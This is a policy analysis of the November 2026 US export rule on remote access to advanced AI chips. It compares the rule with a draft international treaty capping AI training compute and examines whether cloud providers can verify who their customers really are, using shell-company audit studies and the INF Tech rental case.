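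Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that anyone who ships covered chips without a license must tell the recipient in writing that a later change of use may need authorization. The operator must then track how much TPP its restricted-country customers can use across all linked sites at any moment, because signing one more contract can put it over the limit. A billing system can produce that figure easily enough if the ownership records are right.

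Data centers that were already serving restricted-country companies before publication have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that an operator must have the license by then, not just have applied for it. The duty applies to those who provide a "significant volume of compute power", which BIS did not define, although WilmerHale thinks it probably means the same 12,000,000 TPP. The threat of restrictions should worry an operator that needs new American chips every year more than one that already has all the chips it intends to buy.

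### The exception for recommender systems

Online shops and social media companies use recommender systems to choose which products or videos to show each user. BIS decided that these systems do not pose the same danger as other AI systems. A data center can therefore provide any amount of computing power for them without a license if the supplier files information with BIS. To qualify, a system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for ranking, filtering or suggesting commercial products, services or content. A system that generates new text, images, video or software does not qualify.

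According to Katten, the filing must include the customer, the aggregate TPP and the checks the supplier has made. Unusually, the purpose of the computing determines whether anyone needs a license here, and the customer can easily misstate that purpose. A large retailer in China may need thousands of chips to rank products, and the same chips can train a language model at night. The word "exclusively" rules this out, but the filing depends on what the customer has told the data center and what the data center has told the supplier.

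The rule's preamble also seems to conflict with its text. Katten noted that the preamble lets operators already serving recommender systems continue for 90 days and then requires a license, while the text exempts them. The firm advises clients to confirm that the exception is available before relying on it.

### What a chip seller must find out

The know-your-customer duty is in Note 3 to section 744.24(a)(1). BIS had long expected exporters to know their own customers. Under Note 3, a company that sells chips to a foreign data center must also obtain enough information about how the data center checks its customers, and be able to give it to BIS. A seller that cannot do this will have trouble showing that it did not know of a prohibited use.

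Suppose a server maker wants to sell 5,000 chips to the operator in Johor. It asks how the operator screens customers and whether any of them has owners in a restricted country. The operator replies that it has checked every customer's ownership and that Tanjong, its largest customer, has a parent company in Shenzhen. The server maker now knows that a restricted-country company is involved, so it has to find out how much computing power that company can use. If the amount is more than 12,000,000 TPP, the sale needs a license.

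If the operator replies instead that its customer list is confidential, Note 3 treats the refusal as a red flag that "presumptively" gives the seller knowledge of a prohibited use. The same applies if the operator is unable to provide enough information. The seller can still resolve the doubt before it ships, perhaps by getting the information another way. Otherwise it must obtain a license or give up the sale.

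Under the 2024 draft rule, a provider that knew less had less to report. Under Note 3, missing information is a problem for the seller, who can respond by refusing to deliver. A data center that needs the next generation of chips therefore has a commercial reason to examine its customers and disclose what it finds. A seller cannot put this pressure on a data center that is not buying anything, although the license requirement for changes of use still applies to that data center.

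The checks must cover "direct or indirect ownership or control" by people or companies in restricted countries, not just the location of the ultimate parent's headquarters. BIS wanted to stop companies from avoiding the rule by reorganizing or spinning off a subsidiary. If an investor in Shenzhen owned 15 percent of Red River Models, the data center's check should reveal it. But on most accounts of the rule, the rental would not need a license, because Red River is headquartered in Winnipeg and has no Chinese parent. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the license requirement itself as extending to companies owned or controlled by people or companies in restricted countries. If BIS took that view, many more customers would count towards the limit.

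Under Note 3, records of cloud customers stay with the companies involved instead of going into a central register. The data center holds the original files, and the seller gets enough information to justify the sale and keeps a record of it. BIS sees the seller's record if it asks for it or if someone applies for a license. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that companies must obtain and maintain these records, so an investigator could consult them later. But the seller's record describes the data center's customers at the time of the chip sale, and a data center can replace its customers within weeks.

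### A new reading of the 2023 rule

BIS also used the November rule to explain what it believes the law already required. Section 744.23(a)(3), which dates from 2023, requires a license for chips destined for a restricted-country company. BIS says this covers a data center's chips if such a company bought them or is the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than 50 percent of the data center's total computing power.

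A small data center can fail this test without coming near the new limit. If it owns 400 H100s and rents them all to Tanjong, it provides only 6.3 million TPP, but Tanjong uses all of its capacity. At a campus with 100,000 H100s, Tanjong's 10,000 would be a tenth of the total. The 2023 provision, as BIS reads it, would not apply to that rental, but the new limit would. Nvidia has reportedly set its own limit on customers that rent mostly to Chinese companies, and its limit resembles the 50 percent test more than the TPP limit.

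BIS presents this as the meaning of an existing provision, so companies that rented chips to Chinese customers in 2024 may have broken the law. BIS says companies in violation should disclose it voluntarily, and Katten recommends speaking to a lawyer first. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments "contestable", and Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says the earlier rules "arguably" did not prevent remote access.

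The new reading is barely consistent with the old advice. The advice concerned the service a cloud provider sells, while the 2023 provision concerns shipments of chips to the provider, which can be "for" a customer who never takes possession of them. Still, an operator who had read that renting out computing capacity was not subject to the regulations could hardly have guessed that the limit was 50 percent.

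### Five more countries

The November rule also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries unacceptable. Exporters already needed licenses for about 40 other countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule also requires a license for the United Arab Emirates, except for transactions that involve only preapproved entities.

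In the five countries, a buyer with its headquarters or its ultimate parent's headquarters in the United States does not need this license. The exporter must instead send BIS a report by the first business day of the month after each transaction. The report identifies:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents;
- the final destination and any additional end users;
- the product, its export classification and its TPP;
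- the quantity and the date.

An American cloud company's data center in Johor can therefore receive chips without waiting for permission, but BIS learns how many arrived. The company must still obey the separate limit on renting to restricted-country customers.

For an official enforcing a training cap, these monthly reports may be more useful than anything in Note 3. A report of 10,000 H100s delivered to one site gives an upper bound on how fast the site can train with those chips, whoever its customers are. It does not show who is using them or for how long. The reports also leave out deliveries to most of the world, including those to an American company's data center in France.

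BIS can add more countries to the five, and it says that it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion. The consequences it has in mind include import restrictions and a worse position in the American export control system. (The rule also tightens the controls on foreign factories that make advanced chips for Chinese designers, since a company that cannot buy or rent American chips may try to design its own.)

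### Can BIS regulate a rental?

BIS gets its authority over exports from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which already lets it require a license based on who will receive a chip and what the chip is for. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". On that view, section 744.24 still regulates the chip, and renting it to a Chinese company is a use that makes the export objectionable.

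That argument is fairly strong for a new shipment. The server maker knows that Tanjong will use the 5,000 chips it is sending abroad, and its duty arises before they leave. The argument is weaker for chips that the data center already has. The only new event is then a rental contract, a kind of service that BIS used to place outside its regulations, so BIS can regulate it only by describing the change of customer as a transfer. WilmerHale concludes that if the rule does require a license for providing computing capacity as such, it is a significant exception to the old advice, and the firm doubts that the statute clearly allows every part of it.

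The 90-day duty has the least obvious legal basis. An operator that has rented to Tanjong since 2024 has not moved the chips or changed how they are used, and WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify which prohibition a license would lift. BIS could still rely on its reading of the 2023 provision, but only where the restricted-country company bought the chips or uses more than half of the data center.

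BIS's earlier support for new legislation does not help its case. The Remote Access Security Act would expand the 2018 law to let the government restrict foreign adversaries' use of controlled technology through cloud services. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November. WilmerHale reads BIS's support for the bill as a sign that the bureau thought it needed the extra power, and an opponent in court would surely argue the same. BIS could answer that agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm a power they believe they already have. The bill lapses if the Senate does not act before this Congress ends in January 2027.

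There are also signs of disagreement inside the government. BIS (2026) describes the rule in its press statement as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for an agency to say about its own regulation. The rules may also change again. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer report that the president has spoken about possible restrictions on data centers that American companies operate abroad, though it was unclear in late November what policy might follow.

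### What BIS would learn about training

BIS says it wants to make it harder for restricted-country companies to train advanced models. (The rule calls them "SI" models, for "Super Intelligence", because a recent executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence".) Yet neither BIS's summary nor the law firms' detailed accounts describe any duty to report the number of operations in a training run, its start date or its purpose. The 2024 draft would have required reports of the number of operations and the start date for foreign customers' large runs. The 2026 rule requires a license when access exceeds a fixed amount, whether the customer is training a model or running one.

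The purpose of the computing does matter in some cases. An operator may need to know whether Red River is training a model for a client in Shenzhen, because that determines whether the rental needs a license. A supplier that relies on the recommender exception must file information about the customer and the computing power. Because BIS reviews license applications case by case, it can ask what Tanjong intends to train and could require reports on that training as a condition of the license.

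Operators may also collect more than the law requires to protect themselves. Katten advises them to get written statements of what customers will use the chips for, including model training, and to track the computing power that each group of related customers receives across linked sites. It also recommends contracts that let the operator audit a customer and cut off its access. A data center that followed this advice would have most of the information needed to estimate the largest model each customer could train, if it also kept the dates. The November rule would not require the data center to make that estimate for Red River, which is training its own model in Johor, or to send it to anyone.

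## What would a treaty limiting AI training need to know, and do export thresholds supply it?

Officials enforcing a cap on AI training would need to know how much computation goes into each model, no matter who trains it, and to know this before training ends. The export threshold of 12,000,000 TPP applies to the computing power that a company from China or another restricted country can use at one moment. Whether that threshold helps officials track training computation depends a good deal on where the treaty sets its limit.

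### A draft treaty and its numbers

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) Technical Governance Team drafted a complete treaty with commentary on each article. By superintelligence they mean AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They think developers are not on track to make such a system safe, and propose halting progress towards it, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries, and a Coalition Technical Body would run inspections. They concede that the political will does not exist yet and call their numbers best guesses that need more study.

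The draft has three limits, all in FLOP:

- No one may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- No one may give a finished model more than 10²³ operations of further training, or "post-training".
- Any run of more than 10²² operations needs approval in advance.

The limit on further training is lower because it has to cover models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models using more than 10²⁴ operations each, and had published the weights of many of them. Published weights cannot be withdrawn, but a treaty can prohibit training that would improve the models much.

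These limits are low enough that the treaty would have forbidden models that companies had already released for free. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent, because under it the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships they had already built.

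The limits look even lower when converted to dollars. An H100 that averages 40 percent of its peak at 16 bits performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, so 10²⁴ operations take about 700,000 chip-hours. At the illustrative $2 per chip-hour used earlier, that costs $1.4 million, and a run of 10²² operations costs about $14,000. Egan and Heim's customer checks would have started at runs costing about $50 million, so treaty officials would have to deal with far more customers.

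Each country would report every training run above 10²² FLOP to the technical body before training starts, including its own government's runs. The report would include all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be on site and approve the run in writing after checking that the code used only methods on an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model's abilities looked worrying. It could also make exceptions for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Developers could train below 10²² FLOP without approval.

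The draft would also require any cluster with more speed or memory than 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. In the TPP units used for export controls, the speed threshold is 253,184. A single server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, at about 36,000 TPP each, exceeds it.

Scher and colleagues set their threshold at 16 H100s so that a hidden cluster would be too slow to be useful. They assume 8-bit arithmetic and chips that average half their peak speed, in which case 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. A patient developer could finish the two-year run, but the resulting model would probably be out of date.

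WilmerHale called the export threshold "notably low", yet it is 47 times higher than the cluster size in the MIRI draft.

### What treaty officials would have to find out

**Who is training.** The treaty would treat a model the same whether it was trained in Winnipeg or Shenzhen. Red River Models and Tanjong Analytics each rent 10,000 H100s for 90 days, enough to train a model about thirty times larger than the draft's limit allows. The 2024 proposal covered both companies but no American developer. The November 2026 rule requires a license for Tanjong's rental but not for Red River's, as long as Red River works only for itself.

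**Officials would need to know how much computation each model has had.** A bill records what a customer rented, but a developer can train a model at one provider, then copy the weights to another and continue training there. Suppose Red River does 6 × 10²³ operations at each of two companies. Neither provider sees a forbidden run, yet the model has had 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations in total. Red River could also sell the half-trained model to someone else, who finishes it under a different name. Officials would need a record of each model's training across providers and owners, and neither American measure creates one.

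The MIRI draft's definitions and its article on training do not specify whether successive runs on one model count as a single run. A developer could describe ten rounds of post-training, each of 9 × 10²² operations, as ten lawful runs, although together they use nine times the limit. Inspectors would see each round, because each exceeds the 10²² threshold, and they could refuse to approve the next one. They might not see a hundred rounds of 9 × 10²¹, each below that threshold. A negotiated treaty would need a rule for adding runs together.

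Officials would need to know what the chips are doing, because the draft would let data centers run existing models in any quantity, provided that inspectors can verify it. A company that serves a chatbot to millions of people may need thousands of chips without breaking any rule. Officials would also have to distinguish training a new model from further training an old one, because the limits for the two differ tenfold.

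Inspectors need to know where the chips are and be able to visit them. The draft suggests that they should be able to reach every cluster within 12 hours of landing at an airport with international flights. Countries would register each cluster's location, its chips, their serial numbers and the network connecting them within 120 days, and update the register every 90 days. They would also announce any transfer of chips at least 14 days ahead and wait for approval.

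The monthly reports to BIS on chip deliveries to American-owned data centers in Southeast Asia and Brazil would be a start on such a register. But BIS receives them after the chips arrive, and the National Law Review's list of their contents does not include serial numbers or network connections.

**When the run begins.** Learning this in time is hard because modern clusters are fast. Ten thousand H100s at 40 percent of peak reach the draft's reporting threshold in 42 minutes and its ban in just under three days. If Red River signed a contract on Monday and began training on Tuesday morning, it would have a forbidden model by Friday morning. Under the 2024 proposal, its provider would have had 15 calendar days to tell Commerce, so the report could have arrived after the ban was breached. But large customers often book months ahead, and the Bureau of Industry and Security wanted providers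 to report deals they knew they would enter, as well as those already made. A contract for next spring would therefore have given plenty of warning. A license application under the 2026 rule has to come before the access it covers, so Tanjong's would also arrive early enough.

| What treaty officials need | 2024 proposal | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Who:** every developer in every member country, governments included | Foreign customers of American providers and of their foreign resellers | Restricted-country companies that use data centers outside the United States, and customers who train or supply models for them |
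| **Measure:** total FLOP for each model | Estimated FLOP in a run, above a size that Commerce never set | TPP available to the company at one time |
| **Work:** training or not, new model or old | Training of large models that might help in cyberattacks | Any use except commercial recommender systems |
| **Place:** the site, its chips and their connections | The customer's address and apparently the type of chip; no listed item for the site | The site, in a license application; the destination, in monthly reports on some deliveries |
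| **Timing:** before the run starts | Within 15 days of the deal, or of learning about the training | Before the shipment or change of use, where it needs a license |
| **Recipient:** the treaty's technical body, which shares reports with the United States and China | Commerce | The chip seller; BIS on request or in a license application |

The 2024 proposal comes closer to what a treaty needs, chiefly because its reports would have included FLOP and dates. But its reporting threshold was too high. The interim test in Executive Order 14110 started at 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the level at which the draft treaty bans training and ten thousand times the level at which it requires reporting. Commerce could have set a lower threshold without rewriting the rest of the form, although it would have had to justify that threshold by the danger of cyberattacks. The 2026 rule would need a larger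 change because it doesn't require anyone to report FLOP.

Neither measure collects training code or data, which the draft treats as the core of a report. An official with only the FLOP estimate could check the size of a run but not whether it used a forbidden method.

Scher and colleagues do not rely on customer reports to catch cheats either, and instead list inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and devices on the chips themselves. Cluster operators would also have to declare what they are running, and the technical body could rerun some of that work to check the declaration. Customer records would be most useful for these declarations, because a cloud provider can hardly declare the work on 50,000 rented chips without knowing who rented them and what those customers said they were doing.

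### How long a run takes at the export limit

To compare the export threshold with a training cap, one has to turn TPP into operations per second and then multiply by time. TPP is speed in trillions of operations per second times the number of bits, so at 16 bits the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

At 40 percent of peak, 3 × 10¹⁷ of these do useful work. A run of 10²⁴ operations then takes

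10²⁴ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.3 million seconds, or about 39 days

The table below repeats the calculation for other limits. The last column gives the number of H100s that would finish the run in 90 days at 16-bit precision. The export threshold is about 758 H100s.

| Total FLOP | Time at the threshold, 16-bit | Time at the threshold, 8-bit | H100s for a 90-day run, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 9.3 hours | 4.6 hours | 3 |
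| 10²³ | 3.9 days | 1.9 days | 33 |
| 10²⁴ | 39 days | 19 days | 325 |
| 10²⁵ | 386 days | 193 days | 3,250 |
| 10²⁶ | 10.6 years | 5.3 years | 32,500 |

These figures assume that the customer uses every chip day and night for a single training run, and that the chips average at most 40 percent of their peak performance. At the 50 percent that Scher and colleagues assume, each run would take a fifth less time. Breakdowns and trial runs would add time.

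If the treaty set its limit at 10²⁶ operations, a restricted-country company trying to reach it within a year would need an export license long before it succeeded. It would need about 8,000 H100s or their equivalent with 16-bit arithmetic, or about 4,000 with 8-bit arithmetic, and even the smaller number is more than five times the export threshold. With a limit of 10²⁵, the threshold still works fairly well, although a customer just below it could reach the limit in a little over a year, or in about six months with 8-bit arithmetic. With the draft's limit of 10²⁴, the threshold fails, because a company from Shenzhen could rent 700 H100s in Johor without exceeding it and finish a prohibited model in six weeks.

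The 8-bit column matters because the draft counts 8-bit operations in full, and a cluster performs about twice as many of them in a day as 16-bit operations. Scher and colleagues count operations as performed or as their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a 32-bit operation counts as two. If a treaty instead counted each 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one, a cluster's daily total would be the same in either format, but a developer could do twice as much arithmetic under the same limit by switching to 8-bit numbers. Under the draft's rule, an official who knows only a customer's TPP has to assume the shortest format the chips can use. If a developer could train entirely with 4-bit numbers, a cluster at the export threshold would reach 10²⁴ operations in under ten days.

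Using newer chips mostly changes the number of machines and has little effect on the times, since a group of B200s or B300s at the threshold has about the same total TPP as 758 H100s. The conversion is less reliable for a chip with an unusually fast 4-bit mode, which raises its TPP without making it any faster at 16 bits. Dividing that TPP by 16 therefore overstates the chip's training performance. This may explain part of the B300's lead over the B200.

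### Speed limits and totals

The export threshold measures computing speed, while the draft limits the total operations used to train a model, so a rental can exceed one without exceeding the other. The two rentals discussed with the November rule show this. Eight hundred H100s running at 40 percent of peak perform about 5.5 × 10²² operations over a 48-hour weekend, a small fraction of the draft's limit for a new model, yet the rental exceeds the export threshold if the customer is Chinese. Seven hundred H100s rented for three years stay below the threshold but perform 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to train 26 models the draft forbids.

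Export officials still have good reasons to prefer the speed limit. They can apply it before the rental begins, because the number of chips is in the contract, and they don't have to find out what the customer is doing or add up last year's bills. A limit on speed also covers uses other than training. If a Chinese company wants 5,000 H100s in Malaysia to run a finished model for a military customer, BIS can refuse a license, whereas a training cap would not cover that rental.

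Scher and colleagues limit both cluster size and total training compute. The 16-chip cluster limit restricts speed, so that nobody outside a monitored facility can reach the banned total in a reasonable time, and inspectors track the total inside the facilities. The two limits therefore have to be set together. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, raising the cluster limit from 16 H100s to the export threshold of 758, while leaving the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, would cut the time needed for a secret run from two years to about 15 days.

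The same matching could make the export records more useful. Operators who follow the November rule must already know how much TPP each restricted-country customer can use. If they recorded this for every customer, along with the dates, they could calculate a maximum FLOP total for each account. The calculation is simple, but operators would have to extend it to customers whom no export rule covers, and it would produce false alarms. At 16 bits, 100 H100s running continuously at full speed take about four months to perform 10²⁴ operations, so every ordinary business that rented them for a year would appear to have had enough compute to train a prohibited model.

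### Do FLOP limits go out of date?

One objection to a FLOP limit is that developers keep learning to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that reaching a given level of ability takes a third as much computation each year. If that continued, a developer could match today's 10²⁴-operation model with 10²² operations in a little over four years, and would not have to report the run. In three and a half years, 16 H100s could produce what 758 can produce now, which would close the gap in capability between the draft's 16-chip clusters and the export threshold.

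The draft set its limit below the leading models of August 2025 to allow for gains in training efficiency, but the allowance was not large. If efficiency triples each year, it rises about fourfold in the fifteen months to November 2026. On that trend, a developer who stayed just inside the limit when the export rule took effect could have matched a model that needed 4 × 10²⁴ operations in August 2025, the figure Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-R1. To stay as strict, the limit would have had to fall to about 2.5 × 10²³. This extrapolates from older language models, and the true rate since then could well be different. Still, it suggests that if a treaty took two years to negotiate, its limits would need revising at the outset.

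Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, according to the same research. That equals nearly two years of ordinary progress. Officials can plan for a steady decline in the computation needed, but they may have no warning of another jump like that, and a different approach to AI might need few specialized chips.

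One answer is to change the limit. Under the draft, the head of the technical body can lower it immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. Either the United States or China can veto that approval.

Lower limits also require finding smaller clusters, which is harder. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can easily locate a data center with 100,000 H100s and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. They call their own limit of 16 challenging and say that it may have to fall to eight. BIS is unlikely to adopt such low limits, since it wants to keep computing power from particular companies. A treaty official would ask BIS to lower its 12,000,000 TPP threshold, but as chips get faster and cheaper, the companies that sell and rent them will probably ask for a higher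 one.

The draft would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. Scher and colleagues admit that this is controversial and normally a bad idea. They argue that if a treaty limits only computing power, AI abilities can still grow through better methods, and that relatively few people, perhaps tens of thousands at most, have the skills for this work. Inspectors would interview them and encourage whistleblowers. That may slow published research, but it would be much harder to stop a few people from devising a better algorithm and testing it on a small cluster. A cloud provider's records would show nothing unusual if they did.

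In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make good ones more likely. The draft counts this as training but does not say whether the limit covers the operations spent on producing the attempts or only those spent on the adjustments. The attempts can take a large share of the computing, so a developer might stay within the limit if only the adjustments count but exceed it several times over if the attempts count too. The draft also does not say whether to count computation that one model uses to write training examples for another. Counting everything that feeds into the adjustments would be safer, but officials would then have to separate answers that a model writes for its own training from answers it writes for customers.

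Developers can also improve results by giving a finished model more computing power for each answer, as OpenAI has done since its o1 model in 2024. Limits on training don't restrict this. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say that once running a model could cause a catastrophe or substantially automate AI research, governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training, with much more intrusive checks. In August 2025, they thought existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Anyone relying on that judgment at the end of 2026 would have to reassess it for the models available then.

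The export threshold has one advantage over the cap on training, which is that it counts chips regardless of what they are used for. If AI capabilities come to depend more on the computing power used to run models, a record of how much each customer can use at once will become more informative. It still would not show whether a customer was running a dangerous project or a popular chatbot.

The main argument for FLOP limits is that no better measure is available before training. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but no one can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, whereas a developer has to plan how much computing it will use. A numerical limit also leaves less room for dispute. Scher and colleagues compare such a limit to the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

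That argument is convincing for deciding which runs to examine, but weaker for deciding which to forbid, because two models trained with the same number of operations can differ greatly in ability. The draft partly allows for this by having the technical body examine models trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. If these models became more capable each year, officials would have evidence for lowering the limits, but each reduction would give them more runs to examine. A run of 10²² operations on rented H100s costs about $14,000 and would already need written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese one. Lowering the reporting threshold by a factor of three, to keep up with one year of progress, would extend that requirement to some runs costing less than $5,000.

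## Can a cloud provider find out who its customer really is?

A cloud provider can usually confirm that its customer is a registered company and that a real person signed for it. It is much harder to find out who owns the company and who it is working for, because most of the evidence comes from the customer.

### What each check proves

Suppose Tanjong Analytics wants to rent 10,000 H100s without revealing its parent in Shenzhen, so it has a new Singapore company, Selat Data, apply instead. Commenters told the Bureau of Industry and Security after its 2021 notice that cloud providers normally require an email address and a means of payment, but have no common practice beyond that. A provider would examine a rental of this size more closely.

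Selat sends its certificate of incorporation and its director's passport. If both are genuine, the provider knows that the company and the director exist, but not whether the director owns any of the company. Firms that set up companies also supply professional stand-ins, called nominees. Findley, Nielson and Sharman explain in *Behavioral Institutionalism* (2021) that one nominee may act for hundreds of companies without knowing what they do or who owns them. If Selat's director is a nominee, even a careful check of the passport won't tell the provider who owns Selat.

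A payment from a Singapore bank shows that Selat has an account there and that the bank accepted it as a customer. The provider is relying on the bank's check, including any mistakes in it. The payment does not show where Selat got the money, and Tanjong may have lent it. The amount can reveal more than the account, because the rental costs about $43 million and a company with one director and no sales should have trouble explaining where it got that much.

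The network address of each login identifies only the last machine the connection passed through. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, describe how researchers in the United States used proxy servers to make their emails appear to come from Europe and East Asia. Users can also travel to another country and log in from there. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data for use in data centers there, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports that the country is being used to* (2025). If they logged in from Malaysia, the address would have shown their location correctly without revealing that they were Chinese.

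Next the provider asks about beneficial owners. Selat names five shareholders with 20 percent each, so none reaches the 25 percent at which the 2024 proposal would count a shareholder as an owner. Selat would still have to name whoever controls it, but the provider has little evidence of who that is besides Selat's own statement. Public ownership registers may not help much. Findley and colleagues found that companies did not have to prove what they declared in them, and that the British register included a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". A shareholder may also hold the shares for somebody else under a private agreement that appears in no register.

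To find the ultimate parent, the provider has to repeat this for every company in the chain, often in several countries, and it has to stop at the first one that refuses to disclose its owners. An owner's nationality can also differ from the country where the company is headquartered. For example, the founder of INF Tech, a startup that makes AI for finance and health care, is an American citizen. A provider that relied on his nationality would classify INF Tech as American, but it is a restricted-country company because its headquarters are in Shanghai.

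Selat could also pass every check honestly. If it is a real reseller with Singaporean owners, its documents are genuine, its answers are true, and Tanjong's name appears only in its contract with Selat. The provider can require Selat to check its own customers, as the 2024 proposal would have done, but it then depends on how well Selat checks them. NDTV Profit reports that Nvidia has a limit on buyers that rent mostly to Chinese companies. This limit has the same problem, because a buyer that rents to resellers may not know what share of its rentals goes to Chinese companies.

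### When researchers tested the checks

Finance has had know-your-customer rules for decades, and researchers have tested them by posing as customers. For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman invented 21 consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails in their names to 3,773 company-formation firms in 182 countries, asking what a company would cost and which identity documents the firm needed. International rules require such firms to be able to identify the real owner, but one offered to set up the company anonymously "for an extra $25". In 48 percent of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent it asked for none.

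The researchers assigned the emails at random, so they could see what made firms more careful. Mentioning the rules made no difference, even when the email also mentioned penalties. Offering to pay extra to avoid the rules made firms much less likely to ask for certified documents.

Most emails received no answer. Including the unanswered emails, a customer had to approach about 11 firms in the first round, in 2010 and 2011, to find one that would sell an untraceable company. It took about 10 approaches in developed countries and more than 25 in tax havens, which had been under heavy pressure to reform. American firms seldom replied, but 274 of the 660 that did asked for no identification. When the team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, it took about 10 approaches worldwide. Findley and colleagues caution that the small decline may not reflect a real change, because the two rounds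 used different pools of firms, but they found no sign that a decade of stricter rules had helped.

Findley and colleagues report that in several countries that regulate these firms, the firms almost always asked for documents. They concluded that licensing the firms, auditing them and punishing violations works.

For a separate experiment on banks, the researchers registered 12 real companies in places that banks should consider more or less risky, from New Zealand to Pakistan. They wrote to about 5,000 banks up to three times each, asking to open an account. Findley and colleagues report that the banks answered 22.7 percent of the 15,563 emails. Banks are supposed to examine risky customers more closely, but Findley, Nielson and Sharman write in *Banking bad?* (2024) that the banks barely distinguished between risky and harmless companies, if at all. A company that mentioned $30 million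 of business also got much the same treatment as one that mentioned $500,000.

Banks were, however, more likely to refuse customers who insisted on secrecy and companies with ties to Pakistan, which the researchers had chosen to suggest terrorist financing. But about a third of the replies that asked for identity papers did not specify that they had to be the owner's, so a representative's passport might have been enough, as ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) also notes. The researchers judged the banks by their emails, and a bank might have asked harder questions before opening an account. Banks that didn't reply may also have been turning away risky customers, although most of them had ignored a harmless test message too.

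The researchers suspect that banks follow fixed routines. A clerk can easily collect a passport copy from every applicant, but judging which applicants are dangerous takes time and discretion. The president of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets the international rules, similarly complained in 2021 about a "tick-box approach". British regulators found in 2011 that more than half of the banks they surveyed had failed to make the required extra checks on high-risk customers. Some banks gave as their reason that the customers were "very nice".

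### What carries over to cloud computing

A company that can open a bank account under a nominee's name can open a cloud account the same way. Cloud providers would also have a reason to report too much. Under the 2024 draft, the penalty for hiding a large rental could have been far worse for a provider than filing an unnecessary report, which takes some staff time and perhaps annoys a customer. A cautious provider would report every large foreign customer, and officials would have to work out which reports mattered.

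The main difference is the number of customers. Anyone with a few hundred dollars can buy a shell company, but very few businesses can spend $43 million on chips in 90 days. A provider with a few dozen customers of that size can check each one individually instead of following a routine. It can visit their offices, read their audited accounts and talk to the engineers who will use the machines. Selat Data, which has one director, would struggle to satisfy a provider in such a meeting.

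This advantage disappears if the cap is low. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, providers would need to identify customers whose runs cost about $14,000. There would be far more of these customers, most of them ordinary businesses, and providers would probably handle them much as banks handle companies that want an account.

A customer who can afford $43 million for chips can also afford to buy an established company with employees and a respectable history, instead of hiding behind an empty shell. Investigators suspect that something like this has already happened.

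### Three companies that sought chips

The Chinese AI startup INF Tech did not need to hide its identity to rent Nvidia chips. The Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison bought 32 Nvidia server racks with 2,304 Blackwell chips for about $100 million, installed them in Jakarta by October 2025, and rented them to INF Tech. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* summarizes the Wall Street Journal investigation that uncovered the arrangement. Nvidia had sold the chips to Aivres, a Californian server maker, which found INF Tech as a customer before Indosat bought the racks. According to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*, Inspur, a Chinese firm on the American trade blacklist, owns a third of Aivres's parent company.

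Lawyers told the Journal the deal complied with the export rules of the time. INF Tech said it followed those rules and did no military research. BIS's later reading of its 2023 provision makes the deal's legality less certain, because Indosat had lined up its tenant in advance and INF Tech may have been the data center's main user. If the chips are about as fast as B200s, the rental would also be nearly seven times the November 2026 limit.

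An identity check would have worked here, because INF Tech signed the contract in its own name and has its headquarters in Shanghai. No rule required anyone to act on this. But a signature does not identify everyone who will use the chips. Tom's Hardware reports that representatives of Fudan University, where INF Tech's founder heads the AI institute, attended the negotiations, although the university was not a party to the contract.

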